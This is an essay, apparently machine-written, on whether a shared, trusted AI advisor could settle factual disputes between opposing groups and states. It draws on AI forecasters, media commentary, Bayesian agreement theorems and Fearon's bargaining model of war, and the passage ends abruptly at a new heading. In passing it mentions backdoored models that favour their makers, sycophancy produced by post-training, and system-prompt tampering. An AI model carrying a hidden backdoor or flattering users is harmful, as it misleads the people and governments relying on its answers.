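# The case for a shared, trusted AI authority as a means to agreement

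## What is proposed and who proposes it

A shared AI advisor is an AI system, or a set of systems giving the same answers, that people on opposing sides of a dispute consult and trust on questions of fact. In recent years some researchers and journalists have argued that such an advisor could settle factual disputes that block joint decisions, help states reach agreements and reduce polarization, meaning how far apart opposing groups are in their beliefs or how much they dislike each other. Part of the idea dates back about a century, when the American journalist Walter Lippmann called for "intelligence bureaus", expert bodies that would assemble the facts of public affairs and explain them to citizens and officials. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams thinks commercial chatbots are now carrying out that plan in a form Lippmann could not have imagined.

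A dispute about AI itself shows what the advisor would be for. Some people expect progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can design better AI systems, and they think this "intelligence explosion" could end in catastrophe. Others think the danger is exaggerated. While governments disagree about this, they will struggle to agree on limits, because some will see a limit as a worthwhile precaution and others will see it as giving up a lead for nothing. Each side also has little reason to believe the other's experts. Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, points out that AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks, and a government that trails in the race could have a motive to play them up.

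Suppose both governments trust the same source. They ask it the question and get the same estimate, with the same account of the evidence. Each then has a better estimate than before and knows that the other has seen it, so neither can easily go on bargaining as if the risk were zero. Goldhaber claims that good advisors would counsel against an intelligence explosion if, and only if, it really is dangerous. If it is not, the government that wants limits loses its argument for them. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build the advisor to push a policy, because a predetermined answer would destroy the trust that made the answer useful.

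### Facts, values and interests

The two governments might agree fully about the odds and still fail to reach an agreement. Their values might differ, so that one would accept a small chance of disaster to get cures for disease sooner and the other would not. Or their interests might conflict, because both dislike the risk equally but each wants to get there first.

An advisor could settle the factual part of the disagreement where the evidence allows an answer, but it could not settle the part about values by reporting evidence. Where the governments' interests conflict, it could work out which deals would leave both better off than no deal, but it could not make either government want less.

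In practice people mix the three together, which gives an advisor more scope to settle disputes than the distinction suggests. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed forecasts of a world with superhuman AI, made this point in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Opponents of women's rights, for example, seldom rested their case on values alone. They also claimed that women did not want to enter the professions that excluded them, though Shulman remarks that the bar would then have been pointless. Correcting the false premise narrows the dispute, but it is less clear by how much, because people who hold a view on other grounds can usually find a new premise for it.

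Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, raised the harder objection that politics is about power. He suggested that during the 2020 election campaign, an opposition party might have asked an excellent AI advisor how to delay a vaccine. Shulman answered that such sabotage benefits a party only when voters blame the wrong people for the result. He argued that an advisor that helped even 5 percent of voters assign blame correctly, and vote accordingly, would change what parties gain from sabotage. This is a fair reply for conflicts that an electorate can judge, but it does little for a conflict between two states, because no shared electorate can hold both to account.

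### An advisor built to be trusted

The argument has two versions, which need different evidence. In one, people set out to build an AI advisor that deserves trust and can show that it does. Shulman gives the fullest account, using the COVID-19 pandemic as a worked example.

Before the outbreak, specialists already knew that coronaviruses were dangerous. The pandemic cost more than $10 trillion by Shulman's figure, so an honest estimate of the yearly risk would have justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention. In Wuhan, local officials had reason to keep bad news from their superiors. With AI advisors for both local officials and national leaders, the leaders would have had a forecast of how a spreading disease could harm the country and the party, and a local official who raised the alarm could have cited the advice to defend the decision. In the United States, the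 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test failed. A president with a trusted forecast of how the delay would hurt the reelection campaign would have had reason to overrule the agency.

Shulman's next example is Operation Warp Speed, the US government programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before the trials had finished. Shulman thinks the government should have spent at least ten times as much, and that European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Officials hold back because they fear being blamed if a vaccine they bought turns out to be useless. Shulman imagines a public system, "HonestGPT", whose estimates everyone can look up, so that the blame would fall instead on politicians who ignored advice every voter could see. Once vaccines had become a partisan issue, a model built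 by conservatives would have shown conservatives that refusing them was killing their own side's voters.

The story makes a more persuasive case for good advice than for shared advice, because most of its steps need only a leader who trusts some advisor, and each leader could have a different one. The exceptions are the public reference point and the conservative model that gives conservatives unwelcome news. Shulman also tells the story with hindsight. He defends the claim that the answers were available at the time by noting that the people who best understood the technology already believed vaccines could arrive much faster than before. But politicians and the public could not easily tell who those people were.

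Shulman expects hostile camps to use separate AI systems rather than adopt one machine. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model, or take an existing one, and reward it for accurate prediction. They would then use interpretability techniques, which examine what happens inside a neural network, to find what the model represents as true. If the separate systems gave the same answer, that answer would become a natural point of agreement. Shulman compares this with geology. Religions have incompatible creation stories, yet scientists of every religion arrive at the same age for the dinosaurs, and even a bystander who knows no geology can learn something from their agreement.

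Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), gives three reasons why AI might bring people to agree where human experts often fail. First, developers may be able to establish that an AI system aims to find and report the truth, with more confidence than anyone can have about a human adviser. Finnveden adds that this will sometimes take real progress in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Second, AI would make research cheap. Societies already tend to agree where the evidence is overwhelming, and a very large supply of research could produce such evidence on questions that are now unclear. Third, researchers can control what an AI system has seen. They can train it on text from before a certain date, then ask it what happened afterwards and score its answers, which they cannot do with human experts who have lived through the events.

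Forethought recommends winning agreement on AI methods before they have delivered verdicts on current controversies, because people will accept a method more readily while they do not know which side it will favour. Finnveden takes as a model the Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan agency that the US Congress set up in the 1970s so that Congress would depend less on figures from the president's own budget office. Finnveden returned to the subject in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), arguing that most of the danger of AI seizing control comes from leaders who underestimate the risk, since hardly anyone in power wants it to happen. Finnveden's own estimate of the probability would fall by more than half if people could be relied on to hold well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

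Goldhaber applies the same thought to coordination and describes two ways it might happen. In one, nearly everyone has a truthful advisor, learns that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably leave them worse off, and realises that everyone else is learning it too. Support for a halt, which had been private and scattered, becomes visible all at once. In the other, governments consult advisors that explain the strategic position, including the temptation to sabotage a rival's AI projects, and recommend hardware and institutions for verifying compliance with a deal. Goldhaber believes that giving everyone good advice would turn an adversarial game into a cooperative one.

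That last step holds only if the governments are in a stag hunt, where each does best by cooperating so long as the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the others choose. In a stag hunt, the obstacle is doubt about the other players, which shared information can remove, but in a prisoner's dilemma an accurate advisor would tell each government that it would do better by racing. So the argument depends on the factual claim that a runaway process would harm the winner as well as the losers. In a follow-up essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber adds that the advisors could themselves undermine cooperation in a stag hunt. If some groups listen to cautious models while others follow bolder ones, the cautious groups can no longer count on anyone else to hold back.

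### Chatbots that already pull opinion together

In the other version, nobody has to build anything new. Its proponents argue that the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots, which learn to produce language from enormous amounts of text, already draw people towards a common picture of the world.

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes communication technologies that push people's views of reality apart from those that bring them together. Social media pushes them apart because its algorithms give each user a different feed. American network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the sets in use at the dinner hour showed one of three newscasts, and with only three competitors, no network gained much by being different. Matthews groups LLMs with television. For example, after an immigration agent shot a woman dead in Minneapolis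 in January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was asked whether she had been trying to run the agent over. It said she had not, which annoyed many of Musk's admirers, and rival chatbots gave much the same answer.

*Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes a passage in which Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, while LLMs are "a technocratising force" that shifts it back. Williams also gives weight to manner, since a chatbot can go through the evidence on vaccines and autism for as long as someone keeps asking, without fatigue or the condescension that people often hear in human experts. Hvylya reports that Williams nonetheless describes the thesis as highly speculative.

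Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, compares chatbots with search engines in Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*. A search returns a range of pages, so a reader who distrusts vaccines can scroll down to one that supports that view, while a chatbot is designed to return a single best answer. Jerusalem Demsas, in *Are you there Grok?* (The Argument, May 2026), focuses on who can produce what people read. Anyone can post on social media, but only the largest companies and states can afford to train a leading model.

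These historical comparisons are suggestive, but they are weak evidence for predictions. Matthews gives the printing press as the classic diverging technology, because it spread Protestant ideas and let scholars compare contradictory texts side by side. Demsas uses it to illustrate centralization, because it helped make London English the standard and made the records of the modern state possible. If one invention fits both categories, we can't predict much about what chatbots will do by putting them in one. Television is also an uncomfortable precedent, because the consensus it fostered was narrow. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter for siding on air with the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South.

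These writers also implicitly disagree about where opinion would converge. Williams and Hausfather think it would converge on expert opinion. The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished in March 2026, argues that a chatbot learns from both Democrats and Republicans and so pulls each user towards something like the country's average opinion. Expert opinion and average opinion differ on many questions. Smith also notes that a population can come to agree without getting closer to the truth.

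### Why most people get much the same answer

Which destination is the likelier one depends on how a chatbot comes to its answers. Take the question of whether vaccines cause autism.

During pretraining, the model processes a vast body of text and is repeatedly adjusted to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The more often and consistently an answer appears in the text, the more probable it becomes as an output. Skeptical Science calls the resulting spread of likely answers the model's "consensus", but warns that it is not a vote of experts. It is not a vote of the public either. Demsas lists patents, Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and the PLOS scientific journals among the largest sources in the data behind two well-known models, and says that newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of such data than of the internet as a whole. This tilts the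 model's answers to medical questions towards what doctors have published. Smith's average of the country better describes its answers on subjects about which experts have written little.

In post-training, the next stage, people write model answers or choose between pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the system towards the ones they prefer. Hausfather observes that this tends to collapse many plausible replies into one that is safe and helpful. According to Demsas, developers also train their models to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions. After post-training, a model that could have produced a dozen different paragraphs about vaccines nearly always produces the same sort.

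When a user asks a question, the system may first run a search and give the model passages from the results, a step known as retrieval. Newer evidence can then override outdated patterns from pretraining, and the answer moves towards whatever the retrieved pages support. The model also receives a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before the conversation starts. The same instructions apply to everyone who uses the product, which makes the answers even more alike. The system prompt is also the easiest place for an owner to interfere. In 2025, a few new lines in the system prompt led xAI's Grok to praise Hitler.

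Rival AI companies build their models in roughly the same way, use overlapping data, and hire from the same few thousand researchers, so their models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues (2025), whom Smith cites in Asia Times, found that different models gave strikingly similar responses even to open-ended requests.

This explains how a chatbot answers a stranger's question asked without context better than it explains a conversation in which the user has spent weeks telling the chatbot what to think. In The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Clay Shirky of New York University argues that post-training is the step that goes wrong. It trains models on people's preferences, and because people prefer agreement to accuracy, it produces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Shirky recalls that when OpenAI released a less flattering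 model in 2025, users protested so strongly that the company promised within 72 hours to bring the old one back.

Matthews considers sycophancy the main reason for doubt, but guesses that it affects a minority of users after long conversations. The dispute has since become public. John Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 *Financial Times* column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reported that all the main chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) replied that the analysis had left out sycophancy. Brady and Finkel, who have both studied polarization for years, also rejected the conclusion in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. Hausfather worries about a slower process in which companies sell models with different slants and customers pick the one that suits them.

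### Four conditions

A common source can help people agree in at least three ways. People may defer to it, believing a claim because the source made it, in which case they treat it as an epistemic authority. It may persuade them by showing them evidence that they find convincing for themselves. Or it may mediate, without ruling on who is right, by drafting a proposal that both sides can sign. Shulman's local official, who does as the advisor recommends and cites it for protection, defers to it, while Williams's patient chatbot persuades. The method affects how much an advisor depends on each of the conditions below, because someone who can check an argument has less need to trust its source.

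The advisor has to be accurate, or it will spread agreement on a mistake. Demsas concedes that a shared reality need not be a true one. Accuracy is hardest to secure on the questions where people most want help, because the evidence on them leaves room for judgement. Shulman has in mind claims that a fair reading would give a 70 percent chance of being true, but that interested parties treat as certainly true or certainly false.

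People also have to be able to see that the AI is accurate. They can't use it to settle disagreements if they can't tell it from a dishonest one, and Goldhaber expects many groups to advertise "truthful AI" whether or not they have it. Track records can help, as can tests on questions that are new to the system.

All sides have to use the same AI, or systems that give the same answers. The most direct threats to this condition are flattery, slanted models and, as Shulman warns, believers of various kinds asking their AI to protect their convictions from challenge. Forethought suggests a legal rule to prevent a less noticeable failure, in which one product tells different audiences contradictory things.

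The shared AI must also not be under any one side's control. Shulman gives the example of someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI, who would be unwise to rely on ChatGPT's view of the matter. Between states, the worry is a hidden backdoor, a trigger that makes a normally reliable model favor its maker's interests at a critical moment. Shulman thinks this would be fairly easy to solve once AI technology is mature, because each party could train its own system and compare the results. It is harder to solve earlier, when one country or company is well ahead, the others cannot check its work, and the leader will not hand over the model for them to try. Most voters would never be able to check the model themselves. Shulman says they could not make sense of it even with the source code and the full set of weights, so they would have to take the word of somebody they already trusted.

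## When a common source brings beliefs together: the theory

Probability theory gives an exact account of how two people should respond when the same source gives them the same answer. The central formula, Bayes' rule, is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A belief of 80 percent means odds of 4:1, and a belief of 20 percent means odds of 1:4. After a report,

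*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 80 percent likely to be true and Ben thinks it is 20 percent likely. They consult an advisor that answers "true" to 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, so an answer of "true" has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the advisor answers "true", Ann's odds go from 4:1 to 36:1, or about 97 percent, and Ben's go from 1:4 to 9:4, or about 69 percent. The gap between them falls from 60 percentage points to 28. If a second advisor, equally good and independent of the first, gave the same answer, Ann would reach 99.7 percent and Ben 95 percent.

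Ann's odds are still 16 times Ben's after the answer, as they were before it. The gap in percentage points shrinks because both people have moved towards the same end of the scale, where a given ratio of odds makes less difference. For a claim that one side thinks very improbable, the gap can grow before it shrinks. If Ann had started at 20 percent and Ben at 1 percent, the same answer would have taken them to 69 and 8 percent, widening the gap from 19 points to 61, although both trusted the advisor equally.

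Now return to the original pair and change only what Ben thinks of the advisor.

| Ben's view of the advisor | Likelihood ratio Ben uses | Ann afterwards | Ben afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reliable as Ann thinks | 9 | 97% | 69% | 28 points |
| Answers "true" whatever the facts | 1 | 97% | 20% | 77 points |
| Tends to mislead on this subject | 1/3 | 97% | 8% | 90 points |

In every row, the advisor is equally accurate and Ben applies the rule correctly. The psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that the rule allows two people to use different likelihood ratios. An accurate advisor that only one side trusts can therefore leave the two sides further apart than they would have been without it.

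### What people can learn from each other's opinions

Ann and Ben could also treat each other as sources. If Ben doubts the claim because he has seen something that Ann has not, his doubt gives her evidence against it. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2015), describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors are common knowledge between them, then their posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so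 on without end.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that Ann and Ben commonly know to contain the truth. Ann's private information divides this set into pieces. Since it is common knowledge that her posterior is, say, 70 percent, it must be 70 percent in every piece, so the claim has a probability of 70 percent over the whole set. The same argument applies to Ben's posterior. Both figures are the probability of the same claim, over the same set, under the same prior, so they cannot differ.

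Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely cases, in which a claim is true in cases 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben learns only whether it is case 4. In case 1, Ann puts the probability of the claim at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3. Ann can work out Ben's figure because she knows it is not case 4, and Ben can work out hers because it is 1/2 in every case. But Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his figure, because he has not ruled out case 3, in which she would not know whether he was at 1/3 or certain.

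Ben now says "one third" aloud. Ann already knew his estimate, but after the announcement both know that both have ruled out case 4. In case 3, Ann would now be certain that the claim was false. When she answers "one half", Ben learns that it is not case 3 and raises his estimate to 1/2 as well. They now agree, although neither statement would have surprised its hearer at the start.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this kind of exchange always leads to agreement between two people with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of information. The two people take turns stating their probabilities, revise them, and reach the same figure after a finite number of steps. For any number of steps, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting opinions until the last step and then suddenly agree.

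The probability two people agree on may also be worse than the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and ask whether the numbers match. Both say the probability is one in six, so they agree, and exchanging probabilities again won't help. If either revealed their roll, the other would know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare for ideal reasoners, who can usually infer the evidence from the stated probability. The reviewer doubts that people can make those inferences, and thinks they usually need to share what they saw. An advisor that sets out its evidence therefore has an advantage over one that gives only a verdict, even for users who trust it completely.

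In their later paper *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) consider conversations with an expert, meaning someone whose opinion would stay the same if both parties shared everything they knew. They show that even when both parties reason perfectly, the expert can keep repeating one probability while the other person's opinion moves in any direction, so long as it never reaches complete certainty. In one example the expert stays at 3/4 and the listener says 1/4 twice before agreeing. So a user who resists an advisor's answer for some time, or even moves away from it, is not necessarily being stubborn, and an experimenter who measures belief after a short conversation may be measuring it too early.

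### Hearing the answer together

The difference between knowing something and commonly knowing it also affects what people do. For example, two governments in a stag hunt are each willing to slow their AI programme provided the other does. Each privately asks an advisor it trusts and hears that a race would probably end in disaster for both. Both now want a joint halt, but neither knows that the other has asked, so each has to plan for a rival that is still racing. If their spies then report what the other side heard, each government knows the other's view but can't be sure the other knows that it does. Ben was in much the same position before anyone spoke.

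A public answer removes all these doubts. Aumann gives the example of two people who are both present when something happens and see each other there. If the governments receive the answer in the same room, neither has to wonder what the other has heard. They also have to know that both sides trust the source. If a government believes its rival dismisses the advisor as propaganda, it learns very little from seeing the rival listen.

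Chatbots are poorly suited to creating common knowledge because their conversations are private. A viewer of one of the three American newscasts in 1965 could assume that the neighbours had seen much the same thing, but a chatbot user can only guess what the same chatbot told other people. Shulman's "HonestGPT" would come closer to creating common knowledge because anyone could look up its estimates, though making them public would also give wrong answers more influence.

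### People who read the same evidence differently

Aumann's theorem makes the strong assumption that people share a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops this assumption, arguing that an AI system cannot be expected to share a prior with every person it deals with, and that even two people are unlikely to share one. The economist John Harsanyi had defended the assumption by arguing that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might be evidence against this view, since people who respect one another still disagree. But he did not think it was conclusive, because they may suspect each other of biased reasoning.

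A more practical defence is that experience eventually outweighs differences in people's initial beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who gives the truth some chance will eventually learn it from informative evidence, which implies that two people who watch the same evidence for long enough will agree. If that were so, a shared advisor could bring people to agreement given enough time.

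Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that the argument depends on people knowing how to read the evidence. In their example, two people watch an endless series of public signals, each pointing to one of two answers. Suppose Ann is almost sure that 75 percent of the signals will point to the truth, and Ben is almost sure that 76 percent will. Each allows a tiny chance that the signals are worthless. If the share pointing to one answer settles at 75 percent, Ann becomes nearly certain of that answer. Ben thought that share very unlikely if the signals were informative, so he decides that they are worthless and returns to his starting belief. With starting beliefs of one third and two thirds, the final gap is always at least about 33 points. Ann and Ben still disagree about what the signals mean, even though they agree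 about how often future signals will point each way.

The general pattern behind Ben's reaction is familiar, even though the reaction looks perverse for a difference of one percentage point. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would seem conclusive, but residue at every site in the country would make people doubt the instruments. Similarly, a user might begin to suspect an advisor whose answers favoured one party on every question.

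For every standard model of learning, some small uncertainty breaks agreement, but not every small uncertainty does, so the result does not show that disagreement is inevitable. In the cases the economists analyse most fully, much depends on how quickly the probability people assign to a record falls as the record becomes more surprising. Agreement survives if the probability falls very fast, as in the bell-shaped normal distribution, but can fail if it falls slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the uncertainty is small, beliefs come close together for a long period before they separate. That period may be all that matters for a dispute that has to be settled this year. An earlier version of the work by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz notes that lasting differences affect bargaining and coordination.

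Jern and colleagues reach a related conclusion about much shorter encounters with evidence. Two spectators see that white is winning an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, but they disagree about a third fact, who is playing white, which links the evidence to the question of who is better. Jern and colleagues prove that when no such third fact is involved, people who agree on how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, and if it is false, must change their beliefs in the same direction. When a third fact is involved, their beliefs can diverge, and this happened in between 5 and 12 percent of trials in simulations with randomly chosen probabilities.

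Jern and colleagues apply this to an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. Both groups became more convinced of their original view, which psychologists took as a clear case of irrationality. Jern and colleagues suppose instead that each participant thought most experts were on the other side and that researchers tend to find what they expect. On their figures, someone who starts out 80 percent confident that executions deter crime then has good reason to discount the opposing study and ends at about 88 percent, while someone who starts at 20 percent ends at about 12 percent. They claim only that the data cannot rule out this reasoning, not that the participants used it. Anyone who thinks a chatbot's makers belong to the other political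 camp could treat its answers in the same way.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way, and it seems they do some of the time. They gave 417 online participants a chart of how common four invented diseases were, and asked which of two classes of disease a patient had. They then showed two contradictory test results. In one condition, the result against the participant's first diagnosis named a rare disease, so the participant had reason to dismiss it as a mistake and become more confident in that diagnosis. When participants first had to choose which test was more likely to be right, 43 percent became more confident, compared with 22 percent in a control group whose tests named only the class. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less confident, contrary to the theory.

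The philosopher Kevin Dorst objects that accounts of this kind leave out the most familiar feature of polarization, its predictability. By Bayes' rule, a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Before consulting an advisor he trusts, Ben expects a 26 percent chance of hearing "true" and rising to 69 percent, and a 74 percent chance of hearing "false" and falling to about 3 percent. These average to his present 20 percent, so he cannot expect the answer to push him further towards his own side. Yet someone who starts watching a partisan channel can often predict which way their opinions will go. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that predictable polarization can be rational only when the evidence is ambiguous, so that even a careful person cannot be sure how to respond to it correctly. If that is correct, an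 advisor could reduce polarization by making evidence easier to interpret, as well as by supplying more of it.

### Can a source earn trust by being right?

Agreement, then, depends on shared trust in the source as well as its accuracy. An advisor might win that trust by giving answers people can check, but whether it does depends on what they check the answers against.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (2024) analyses people who never learn the true answer to any question and can check a source only against their own reasoning. Even if that reasoning is very poor, its errors cancel out over many questions as long as they are random, and people end up trusting each source exactly as much as it deserves. This is encouraging for a shared advisor, because users need not know much to recognise a good one.

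The trouble starts when people's reasoning leans slightly towards their party and they don't realise it. In the simplest version of the model,

*perceived accuracy = α + β × (b / a)*

where α is how closely the source's reports track the truth, β is how closely they track the party's line, and a and b are the same two quantities for the person's own reasoning. Take someone whose reasoning is weak, with a correlation of 0.10 with the truth and 0.08 with the party line. This person correctly gives a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.8 a rating of 0.8. But a partisan source with an accuracy of only 0.2 and a slant of 0.9 gets 0.92. A person with the opposite bias rates the partisan source at −0.52 and treats it as misleading. A small bias has a large effect here because the person's reasoning is so weak that even slight agreement with it looks impressive.

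Gentzkow and colleagues find that if everyone uses the same unbiased source, disagreement generally stays small even when the users are biased. This is probably the best theoretical support for a shared advisor, but it assumes that people keep using the same source. Once slanted sources are available, slightly biased people may prefer them, and hearing from a wide range of sources does not reliably reduce disagreement.

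People can do better when they later learn who was right. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and a predictive model discussing one patient after another. They exchange estimates until they are close, and then both learn what happened to the patient. The theorem doesn't require a common prior, but it does require each party to be calibrated. Roughly, this means that when the doctor says 70 percent after the model has said 40, the outcome occurs in about 70 percent of such cases. If both are calibrated over enough patients, they come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of the cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. For agreement within 10 points in 90 percent of cases, the limit is 1,000 rounds, though many conversations would be shorter. Their final estimates are also more accurate than either party's initial ones.

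The result extends to any number of people, even if they are not all calibrated with one another, as long as each is calibrated with one central party and that party is calibrated with each of them. This is close to a mathematical description of a shared advisor. But the proof relies on a long series of similar questions with known outcomes, such as those about patients or the weather. There is no such series for the question of whether an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe.

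A good record on checkable questions also does not automatically carry over to disputed ones. Suppose Ben is deciding whether the advisor is honest about everything or honest except where its makers have a political interest. Both possibilities predict correct answers about chemistry and train times, so a thousand such answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two possibilities and do not help him decide which is true.

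Answers help when a slanted advisor would be less likely than an honest one to give them. Suppose Ben initially sees a 10 percent chance that the advisor is honest, and thinks a slanted one would answer "true" to his original question regardless of the facts. An answer of "true" then raises his confidence in the claim only from 20 percent to 21. If he had first seen the advisor give three separate answers that embarrassed its makers' side, each three times as likely from an honest advisor as from a slanted one, his confidence in its honesty would have risen to 75 percent, and the same "true" would have raised his confidence in the claim to about 42 percent.

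## International agreements: what a trusted third party can supply

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee how it would end should prefer to settle on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they so often fail to. A shared advisor that provides better information can remove only some of the obstacles.

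Suppose two states, A and B, have to divide something worth 100. Either can go to war instead, in which case the winner takes everything and each side pays a cost of 10. Both think A has a 60 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. These splits form the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning in percent, and the costs are c_A and c_B,

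*bargaining range = from p − c_A to p + c_B*

The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so a deal always exists as long as war costs something, leaders do not enjoy gambling, and they can divide the prize. Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne that two princes want, but Fearon thinks states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

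Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent and B puts A's chance at 45. A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from a war, so it will not accept less than 65. B expects 55 − 10 = 45, so it will leave A at most 55. No deal satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 30 points, more than the 20 they would lose between them by fighting. If an advisor they both trust persuades them that A's chance is 60 percent, both will again accept any deal that gives A between 50 and 70.

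A deal is possible whenever the two sides' estimates differ by less than 20 points, so the advisor does not have to bring them to the same number. The more they would lose by fighting, the further apart their estimates can be. The number also does not have to be right. If both came to believe that A's chance of winning was 80 percent, they would settle somewhere between 70 and 90, and B would avoid a war by giving up more than the true odds required.

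### Why governments hide what they know

Fearon does not think a difference of opinion is enough to explain a war. Each government knows that the other has military secrets, so each should doubt its own estimate. Both could gain by pooling what they know, and the puzzle is why they don't.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows one reason states can fail to reach an agreement. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered more. But they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less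 likely to work.

Governments also bluff. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" a few days earlier, and Germany's leaders discounted the warning because Russia had reason to give it whether or not it meant to fight.

A government can gain by bluffing because outsiders cannot observe how much it would mind a war. In the earlier case, where both sides put A's chance at 60 percent, suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. A resolute B, with a cost of 10, will let A have up to 70 rather than fight, and a reluctant B, with a cost of 30, will let A have up to 90. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If it demands 90, it gets 90 from a reluctant B and a war worth 50 from a resolute one. A therefore does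 better on average by demanding 90, and deliberately risking war, whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to be reluctant. This gives B a reason to claim to be resolute even if it is reluctant.

An advisor working from public evidence could probably say more about military strength than about resolve. An outsider can use budgets, satellite images and past campaigns to help judge who would win a war. This evidence is much less useful for judging how much loss leaders would accept to keep a province, which the leaders themselves may not know until they have to decide.

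### Promises that a shared forecast cannot secure

Two governments can agree on all the facts and still fight. Suppose A would win 75 percent of the time if it struck first and 45 percent of the time if B did, and both know this. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 65, because it could expect that much from attacking. B could expect 45 from attacking, so it will leave A at most 55. Conflicting estimates produced the same deadlock with the same numbers, but here an advisor has no mistaken belief to correct. Both states would prefer a fair split to a war in which neither struck first, but neither can bind itself not to strike first.

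Fearon calls this a commitment problem and thinks a more common version involves a rising power. Suppose A and B divide 100 this decade and another 100 in the next. As A grows stronger, its chance of winning a war rises from 30 percent now to 80 percent in the next decade. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner of a war now takes all 200. For B, fighting now is worth 70 percent of 200, less 10, which is 130. If B waits, A can demand 90 in the next decade, because war will then be worth only 10 to B. Even if A gives B all of the first 100, B ends up with only 110, so B attacks now.

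A binding promise would have left both better off. If A took only 30 in each decade, it would get 60 in all, compared with the 50 it expects from war, and B would get 140. But both sides know that A will be able to get 90 in the second decade, and no court can hold it to 30.

An accurate advisor can even cause this war. Suppose B had wrongly expected A's chance of winning to reach only 50 percent. B would have counted on keeping 40 in the second decade, and a generous offer in the first would have kept the peace. When the advisor corrects the forecast to 80 percent, no offer is generous enough. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. A government would be in B's position if its advisor told it that a rival's lead in AI would soon be decisive.

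Fearon notes that the rising state could avoid war by limiting its own growth. If A could reliably hold its future chance of winning at 50 percent, it could secure peace and end up with more than it would get from a war. A limit on AI training could work this way, but B would have to be able to check that A was keeping to it, so the two governments would need an inspector more than a forecaster.

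Fearon finds it far-fetched that two governments in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate if the other will, would fail to coordinate by talking. If Fearon is right, an advisor on AI risk would help mainly by convincing rivals that a race would harm the winner too. They could then arrange a halt themselves.

### When governments believe a mediator

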